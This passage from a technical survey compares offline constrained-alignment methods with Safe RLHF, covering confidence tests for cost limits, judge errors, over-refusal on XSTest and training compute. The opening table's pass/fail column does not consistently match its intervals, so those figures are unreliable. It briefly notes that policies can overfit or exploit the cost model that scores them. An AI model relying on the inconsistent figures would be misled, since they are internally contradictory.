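| λ | Required improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) | Interval wholly above the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
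| 0.10 | −1.4 | −1.48 to −0.90 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.67 | No |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.24 to 1.91 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 2.49 to 3.07 | No |
| 0.90 | 3.5 | 3.61 to 4.14 | Yes |
| 1.13 | 4.2 | 3.89 to 4.38 | No |
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 4.10 to 4.67 | No |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 5.00 to 5.39 | No |

The prediction is good, with the midpoint of every interval within about 0.4 points of the requirement over a range of nearly seven points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the constraints are "nearly satisfied", but only two of the eight models clearly meet their requirement, and the one with the strictest requirement probably misses it slightly. At the three strictest levels, the midpoints fall 0.1 to 0.2 points below the requirement, so a developer with a strict limit should expect a small shortfall.

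The intervals come from resampling the test results 1,000 times. If the resampling treated the two responses to a prompt as independent, the intervals are too narrow. For a limit relative to the reference model, Miller recommends testing both models on the same prompts and analyzing the difference between their scores on each prompt. If the two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 29% smaller than it would be if the two averages were compared separately.

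Few of the models pass because the correct multiplier puts a policy exactly at the limit, where a check with a 5% error rate rejects it 95% of the time. The developer therefore has to train for a stricter limit than the check uses. A model passes 95% of the time if its true cost is about 3.3 standard errors below the check's limit. For C-DPO's test set, that margin is 0.5 to 1.2 points.

In the running example, a check might use 2,000 prompts of this kind with one response each. Training for a limit of −0.1 raises λ from 0.66 to 0.71 and lowers the expected reward from 1.20 to 1.16. The resulting policy passes this check against a limit of zero about 95% of the time.

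Huang and colleagues left PeCAN out of this test because it doesn't use reward and safety models. That is a weak reason, since a cost model can score any model's responses. The test is also more important for PeCAN because its preliminary models contain errors.

### When the cost model is wrong

A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, testing on more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. This risk is greatest when the same cost model is used for both training and testing, as in the C-DPO and MoCAN experiments.

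Kim and colleagues provide evidence that this matters. They trained MoCAN and PeCAN with the published code and scored the responses with Safe RLHF's later "unified" cost model:

| Model | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| MoCAN, λ = 0.1 | 1.64 | 40.5% |
| MoCAN, λ = 0.5 | 1.59 | 40.1% |
| MoCAN, λ = 0.9 | 0.91 | 45.1% |
| MoCAN, λ = 2.0 | 0.24 | 49.8% |
| PeCAN, λ = 0.15 | 0.38 | 48.4% |
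| PeCAN, λ = 1.0 | −3.94 | 87.9% |
| PeCAN, λ = 3.2 | −4.33 | 90.6% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 2.0 improved MoCAN's safety by 1.4 points here, whereas Huang and colleagues measured an improvement of about 6.4 points. A difference in scale between the two cost models explains little of this discrepancy, because the gap between SafeDPO and DPO trained for helpfulness is 11.2 points on the older cost model and 8.2 on the newer one, a ratio of only 1.4.

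The other possible causes are differences between the two sets of training runs and overfitting to the older cost model. PeCAN never used the older cost model in training and did much better on the newer one, which makes overfitting more plausible. Scoring Huang and colleagues' original models with the newer cost model would settle the question.

Safe RLHF shows a similar effect. When scored by the older reward and cost models, it had the highest helpfulness score (10 on a scale from 0 to 10) and the lowest average cost. Kim and colleagues report that this lead disappeared when the unified models or GPT-4 did the scoring. They attribute the original lead to the fact that the older models closely resembled the ones used to train Safe RLHF. A check should therefore use a cost model that had no role in training, preferably one built from different data.

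### What GPT-4 and human judges add

GPT-4 is more independent of the training data, but it has its own biases. It gave SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score of the methods Kim and colleagues compared. Human annotators, however, called 87% of the reference model's responses helpful, but only 50% of SafeDPO's and 50% of Safe RLHF's.

The instructions explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues told the annotators to ignore morality and personal safety when judging helpfulness, while GPT-4's instructions didn't mention this distinction. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 tends to rate safer answers as more helpful. If so, a developer who relies on its ratings may not notice how much a strict limit reduces usefulness.

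The judges also disagree about safety. GPT-4 rated none of SafeDPO's responses unsafe, while the unified cost model rated 2.8% unsafe, the older cost model 4% and the annotators 5.7%. SafeDPO would therefore meet a 5% limit according to all the judges except the annotators. The annotators saw only 200 responses to 100 prompts, so their figure has a standard error of at least 1.6 points and could differ from the cost models' figures by chance.

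Win rates, the other common output of GPT-4 judges, can't show whether a model meets an absolute safety limit, because they only compare the model with its reference.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A small set of human labels can show how often an automatic judge is wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use such labels to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit a. Let T be the chance that the judge flags an unsafe response and F the chance that it flags a safe one. A model exactly at the limit then gets flagged at the rate

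a′ = F + (T − F) a.

To allow for chance, the test accepts the model only if the judge flags less than

a′ − 1.645 √( a′(1 − a′)/N + a² T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − a)² F(1 − F)/n₀ ),

where N is the number of responses with only the judge's label, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe responses with human labels. The last two terms account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

Suppose the limit is 10% unsafe responses, the judge labels 10,000 responses, and humans label another 500, of which 50 are unsafe. The table shows how safe a model must really be to have an even chance of passing:

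| Test | True unsafe share with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| The 500 human labels alone | 7.8% |
| Judge with T = 85%, F = 15% | 6.1% |
| The same judge, with error rates known exactly | 9.0% |
| Judge with T = 95%, F = 2% | 8.7% |

If the judge is right 85% of the time, which is about the label accuracy of Safe RLHF's cost model in its later rounds, the test is worse than one that uses the human labels alone. The main cause is uncertainty about F, which more automatic labels can't reduce. With a more accurate judge, the 10,000 extra labels improve the test. Feng and colleagues prove conditions under which the judge helps, and their experiments, which include SafeRLHF data, match the theory.

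The human-labeled responses must come from the trained model. Labels on the original preference data would measure the judge's error rates on Alpaca's answers, and training may have moved the model toward answers that the judge misclassifies more often.

### Tests that can reject a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) makes the check part of the training procedure. Its method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. It trains the model with reinforcement learning under a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. It then uses the safety set to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found",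 and the developer may go back to an earlier model.

The test uses only the finished model's responses, so it works equally well after offline training. With C-DPO's published figures and a limit of zero, the model trained at λ = 1 would pass, because its bound is about −9.0 even if all five responses to a prompt have the same cost. Plain DPO would fail, with an average cost of 12.45. For the model trained at λ = 0.4, the developer would need each prompt's average cost to decide.

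Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model above the limit is at most δ, a number the developer chooses. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this as a high-probability guarantee on the deployed policy. The guarantee does not mean that an accepted model is safe with probability 1 − δ. If every model a developer trains is slightly above the limit, a few will pass, and every accepted model will be unsafe.

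The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. A bound based on Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but requires knowing the range of possible costs. If costs lie between −40 and 40, this bound adds 2.2 points to the average cost over 2,000 prompts. The C-DPO model at λ = 0.4 would then fail, while the one at λ = 1 would still pass.

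The experiments provide limited evidence that the safety test works. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. But every candidate passed the test and was also safe on a larger dataset, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. They mainly support the strict training constraint. In a second experiment, with one trial at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

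A bigger problem in these experiments is that the cost model's zero is arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the model on preferences alone, without Safe RLHF's safe/unsafe label terms. A guarantee that the average cost is below zero therefore doesn't show that the responses are safe on average. The printed algorithm also compares the cost with zero without first subtracting the limit, which would make the test too lenient for any limit below zero.

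Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. If a developer tests ten models that are exactly at the limit, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. This is a risk for P-SACPO, where trying another mixture of two models takes almost no computation. One remedy is to fix the testing order in advance, from the model expected to be safest to the one expected to be most helpful, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe model can then be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

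### Prompts that differ from the test set

Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use. A small change in the mix can push a model over its limit if it is already close. For example, if attackers find prompts on which the C-DPO model at λ = 0.4 has an average cost of 10, the overall average rises above zero once these make up 5.5% of all prompts. The cost model may also be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. A developer can compute a separate bound for each kind of prompt, including known attacks, but no bound covers attacks missing from the test set.

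The test set also needs harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything would pass any check on harmful ones. Kim and colleagues used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the model trained with SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the unsafe prompts but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe ones. The model trained with SACPO refused 2.4% of the safe prompts, but 14% of its answers to the unsafe prompts were harmful.

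## Results compared with Safe RLHF

Most of the offline methods aim to match Safe RLHF with fewer resources, but the studies compare them with different versions of it. Dai and colleagues released Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3, one from each round of data collection and training. The cost limit was 0 for Beaver-v1 and −3 for the other two. Wachi and colleagues note that they trained SACPO under the same conditions as Beaver-v1, while Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 had more and better data. If an offline method performs worse than Beaver-v3, its smaller dataset may be the reason.

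The versions also answer differently. When a user claimed that the crime rate of the poor is always high, Beaver-v1 answered that this depends on the country and the circumstances. Beaver-v3 answered, "Poverty does not cause crime; it is a consequence of it." This is only one example, but it shows that a later version is not better on every prompt.

Kim and colleagues retrained Safe RLHF from the same fine-tuned model they used for SafeDPO. They ran the official code with the published settings, except that they set the batch size to 8 so the run would fit in memory.

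### The reported results

Each pair of scores below lists the offline method first and Safe RLHF second. Win rates are against the supervised model, and a lower cost means safer responses.

| Offline method | Safe RLHF version | Offline method's base model | Test prompts | Judge | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | Beaver-v1 | Llama 2, 7B | 2,000 from BeaverTails | Reward and cost models | Reward 4.26 / 0.39 | Cost −0.58 / −11.64 |
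| C-DPO, λ = 1 | Beaver-v1 | Llama 2, 7B | 2,000 from BeaverTails | Reward and cost models | Reward 2.90 / 0.39 | Cost −9.47 / −11.64 |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | Beaver-v1 | Alpaca-7B | 129 ordinary, 83 red-teaming | GPT-4 | Wins 72.2% / 59.6% | Wins 69.7% / 69.2% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.75 | Beaver-v1 | Alpaca-7B | 129 ordinary, 83 red-teaming | GPT-4 | Wins 76.4% / 59.6% | Wins 76.8% / 69.2% |
| MoCAN | Beaver-v1 | Alpaca-7B | Ordinary and red-teaming | GPT-4-turbo | Win rates, in plots | MoCAN safer at equal helpfulness |
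| SafeDPO | Retrained | Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned further | 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF | Five people | Helpful 49.9% / 49.7% | Safe 94.3% / 93.2% |
| SafeDPO | Retrained | Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned further | 450 from XSTest | GPT-5.1 | Safe prompts refused 12.4% / 3.2% | Harmless 100% / 84.5% |
| PD-DPO | Beaver-v3 | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF test set | Reward and cost models, GPT-4 | Beaver-v3 ahead overall | Beaver-v3 ahead overall |
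| PD-DPO | Beaver-v3 | Alpaca-7B | TruthfulQA | Reward and cost models | PD-DPO ahead overall | PD-DPO ahead overall |

Most of this evidence comes from one model, Alpaca-7B, and one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. C-DPO was trained on BeaverTails, which comes from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF. AlpacaEval, XSTest and TruthfulQA were used only for testing.

Newer comparisons mostly involve smaller models. *BSO* reports better results than Safe RLHF at 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Chittepu and colleagues compared their online method, HC-RLHF, with Safe RLHF at 1.5 billion. Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO at 13 billion parameters but report no Safe RLHF result at that size. It is unknown how the methods compare on models as large and capable as current ones.

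### Comparing at equal safety

A study that tests each method at a single setting can easily rank them wrongly. In the running example, the network that can change only how often it refuses looks more helpful than the ideal policy at λ = 0.66, with an expected reward of 1.39 against 1.20, but it is also more harmful. When both have an expected cost of zero, its expected reward is only 0.87.

A fair comparison has four steps:

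1. Train each method at several limits, multipliers or margins, from the same starting model and data.
2. Score all the models on the same prompts, using judges that played no part in training.
3. Plot helpfulness against safety for each method, and read off each method's helpfulness at the same level of safety.
4. Resample the prompts, and ideally repeat the training, to see how much the difference varies.

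SACPO and C-DPO each have published results for several settings, so they can be roughly compared with Beaver-v1. Beaver-v1 has only one setting, so the comparison has to be made at its level of safety.

SACPO at β/λ = 0.05 is almost exactly as safe as Beaver-v1 by GPT-4's judgment, and its helpfulness win rate is 12.6 points higher. With 129 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points if the two win rates are independent. SACPO is therefore probably more helpful, but the true lead could be small.

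The match in safety is also uncertain, since the difference between the two harmlessness win rates has a standard error of about 7 points. This matters less, because SACPO loses little helpfulness as it gets safer. When its harmlessness win rate rises from 69.7% to 80.5%, its helpfulness win rate falls by only 3.7 points, so a 7-point error in matching safety would change the helpfulness lead by 2 or 3 points.

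Part of SACPO's lead may be due to Beaver-v1 being a weak baseline. In the same study, a model trained with DPO on safety labels alone, without a constraint, was about as helpful as Beaver-v1 (60.5%) and apparently safer (81.1%).

C-DPO's λ = 0.4 model is too far from Beaver-v1 in cost for a useful comparison. The λ = 1 model's cost is only 2.2 points higher than Beaver-v1's, and its reward is 2.5 points higher. Between λ = 0.4 and λ = 1, C-DPO lost about 0.15 points of reward for each point that cost fell. If that rate continued, C-DPO would have a reward of about 2.6 at Beaver-v1's cost, compared with Beaver-v1's 0.39. The rate would have to be more than seven times higher for Beaver-v1 to match C-DPO's reward at that cost.

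The test favored C-DPO because the models that scored the responses had also labeled its training data. C-DPO also started from a different supervised model, whose reward of 1.78 was already higher than Beaver-v1's. C-DPO's lead may come as much from that starting point as from the training method.

MoCAN also beat Beaver-v1 on safety at equal helpfulness in the tests by Huang and colleagues. This comparison isolates the training method better than most, because Beaver-v1 presumably trained on the same reward and cost models that MoCAN used, or very similar ones. The result suggests that offline training can compete with online training when both use the same reward and cost scores, although Beaver-v1 is again only one point of comparison.

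### SafeDPO and the retrained baseline

In the human evaluation by Kim and colleagues, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF were almost equally safe and almost equally helpful. Their similar safety makes their helpfulness directly comparable. This is the cleanest of the head-to-head results because the two models also had the same starting point and the evaluation used no automatic judge.

With 200 responses per model, though, the difference between the two methods has a standard error of up to 2.4 points for safety and 5 points for helpfulness. The true helpfulness rates could therefore differ by about 10 points in either direction. The starting model gave safe answers 43% of the time, so both methods improved safety by about 50 points.

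On XSTest, the two methods behaved very differently. Converted to numbers of prompts, the results were:

| Method | Safe prompts fully or partly refused (of 250) | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0 | 171 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 10 | 37 |
| Safe RLHF, retrained | 8 | 31 |
| SACPO | 6 | 28 |
| P-SACPO | 3 | 31 |
| SafeDPO | 31 | 0 |

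Both differences between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF are too large to be due to chance. But the two models trade off helpfulness and safety differently, so the counts don't show which method is better.

If 1% of prompts are unsafe and the other 99% resemble XSTest's safe prompts, SafeDPO would produce about 91 more unnecessary refusals and 1.6 fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF per 1,000 prompts. SafeDPO would then be the better choice for a developer who considers one harmful answer at least as bad as 59 unnecessary refusals. In practice the threshold would be lower, because ordinary requests rarely sound as dangerous as those in XSTest.

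The two models were equally safe on the PKU-SafeRLHF questions, which resemble their training data, but not on XSTest. SafeDPO may have learned a more general tendency to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. The two benchmarks also used different judges, which could explain part of the contrast.

Safe RLHF, SACPO and P-SACPO gave similar numbers of harmful answers on XSTest, so their refusals can be compared fairly. The counts of 8, 6 and 3 are too close to rank the methods. SACPO was more helpful than Beaver-v1, but it didn't clearly reduce unnecessary refusals in this test, which used a retrained Safe RLHF model instead of Beaver-v1. DPO on harmlessness labels again came close to Safe RLHF.

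Wachi and colleagues say that Safe RLHF often leads to exaggerated safety, which makes its answers harmless but unhelpful. The retrained model refused only 3.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, so this test gives that claim little support. However, XSTest doesn't measure unhelpful answers that aren't refusals.

### PD-DPO and Beaver-v3

Du and colleagues compared PD-DPO with Beaver-v3, the most demanding baseline, and with several offline methods. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, with Safe RLHF's v1.0 reward and cost models as judges, PD-DPO with λ at 2, 3 or 4 beat most of the offline methods and was comparable to P-SACPO, but it lost to Beaver-v3. Those judges might be biased toward Beaver-v3, which belongs to the same family, but GPT-4 also ranked it above PD-DPO.

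The PD-DPO and Safe RLHF models were not trained to meet the same limit. The PD-DPO models with a fixed λ had no limit, and the adaptive version was trained with a different cost model from Beaver-v3's, so their limits are not on the same scale.

On these prompts, GPT-4 tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the models it rated as safer, even though a stricter limit would normally reduce helpfulness. Du and colleagues suggest this is because the questions are safety-sensitive and GPT-4 is biased toward safer models. If so, Beaver-v3's strict limit raised both its safety and helpfulness ratings.

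On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, PD-DPO beat every other method, including Beaver-v3. The reward and cost models still scored the answers, so the result reflects helpfulness and harmlessness rather than truthfulness. Most of these questions are not requests for anything dangerous, so a strict limit may bring little benefit. That could explain why the ranking changed, but Du and colleagues did not test this explanation.

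The SafeDPO model in this comparison also differs from the one that tied with Safe RLHF. Du and colleagues trained it directly from Alpaca-7B, without the extra supervised fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues had done. This gave all the newly trained methods the same starting point, but it may have weakened SafeDPO.

### Online and offline training

Automatic scores of Safe RLHF's helpfulness conflict. In the C-DPO study, the Safe RLHF model Beaver-v1 had an average reward of 0.39, while DPO trained for reward alone reached 6.16. Kim and colleagues found the reverse when they scored responses with the v1.0 reward model. Their retrained Safe RLHF model scored 10 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for DPO trained for helpfulness and 1.3 for SafeDPO.

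These studies used different starting models and training runs, and at least one of those differences must matter a great deal. Outperforming one Safe RLHF model is therefore weak evidence that a method would outperform another.

The retrained model's high score may reflect a real strength of online training. PPO can find high-scoring answers that are missing from the stored pairs, and penalize harmful ones that are also missing. This is an advantage if the scoring models are accurate, but otherwise PPO can find and reinforce answers that they overrate.

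In this case, the extra reward seems to have been worth little, since Safe RLHF's lead disappeared under other judges.

Beaver-v3 is the better evidence for online training, since GPT-4 also preferred it. Du and colleagues describe its lead over PD-DPO as a trade-off between performance and memory, similar to what earlier work reported between DPO and reinforcement learning. But Beaver-v3 also had two more rounds of human annotation than Beaver-v1, so training an offline method on the data from all three rounds would show how much of the lead comes from reinforcement learning. Comparing HC-RLHF with SACPO or MoCAN at the same limit would also be useful, because Safe RLHF is no longer the only online option.

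### Memory and training time

The offline methods have a clearer advantage in computation. The table combines the reported hardware and times with the estimates from earlier sections:

| Method | Models it needs trained | Hardware | Time for one final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward, cost and policy, plus critics | 8 A800 processors, 80 GB each (Beaver-v3) | 40–60 hours (estimate) |
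| C-DPO | Reward, cost and policy | 1 processor, 40 GB | Up to 15 DPO runs |
| MoCAN | Reward, cost and policy | 1 A6000, 48 GB | 15 hours |
| PeCAN | Helpful, safe and final policies | 1 A6000, 48 GB | About 45 hours |
| SACPO | Helpful and final policies | 8 A100 processors, 80 GB each | 2 hours |
| PD-DPO, fixed λ | Helpful and final policies | 1 GH200, 96 GB | — |
| SafeDPO | Final policy | 16 A100 processors | — |

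The times for C-DPO and MoCAN exclude the training of the reward and cost models, and none of the times includes collecting human labels.

A rough calculation shows why Safe RLHF needs so much memory. Standard training takes about 16 bytes for each trainable weight, to hold the weight itself, its gradient and the optimizer's records. A frozen weight takes 2 bytes. Safe RLHF trains a policy and two critics, and also runs frozen reference, reward and cost models. If each has 7 billion weights, this comes to 378 GB:

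3 × 7 × 16 + 3 × 7 × 2 = 378.

DPO trains one policy against one frozen reference model, which takes 112 GB of memory for the policy and 14 GB for the reference model, or 126 GB in total. These figures exclude the memory for processing the text. More compact formats and LoRA reduce them. Du and colleagues trained PD-DPO on a single 96 GB processor, but say that Beaver-v3's training could not run on one.

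Hours are harder to compare because the processors differ. SACPO took two hours on eight processors, or 16 processor-hours. If the estimate of 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF refers to eight similar processors, the total is 320 to 480 processor-hours, or 20 to 30 times as many. The estimate doesn't specify the hardware, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

A single SACPO run also doesn't include the search for the multiplier, which Safe RLHF adjusts as it trains. Trying four strengths of the safety step takes one helpfulness step and four safety steps, about 40 processor-hours in total. On the same assumption, that is still about a tenth of Safe RLHF's training time.
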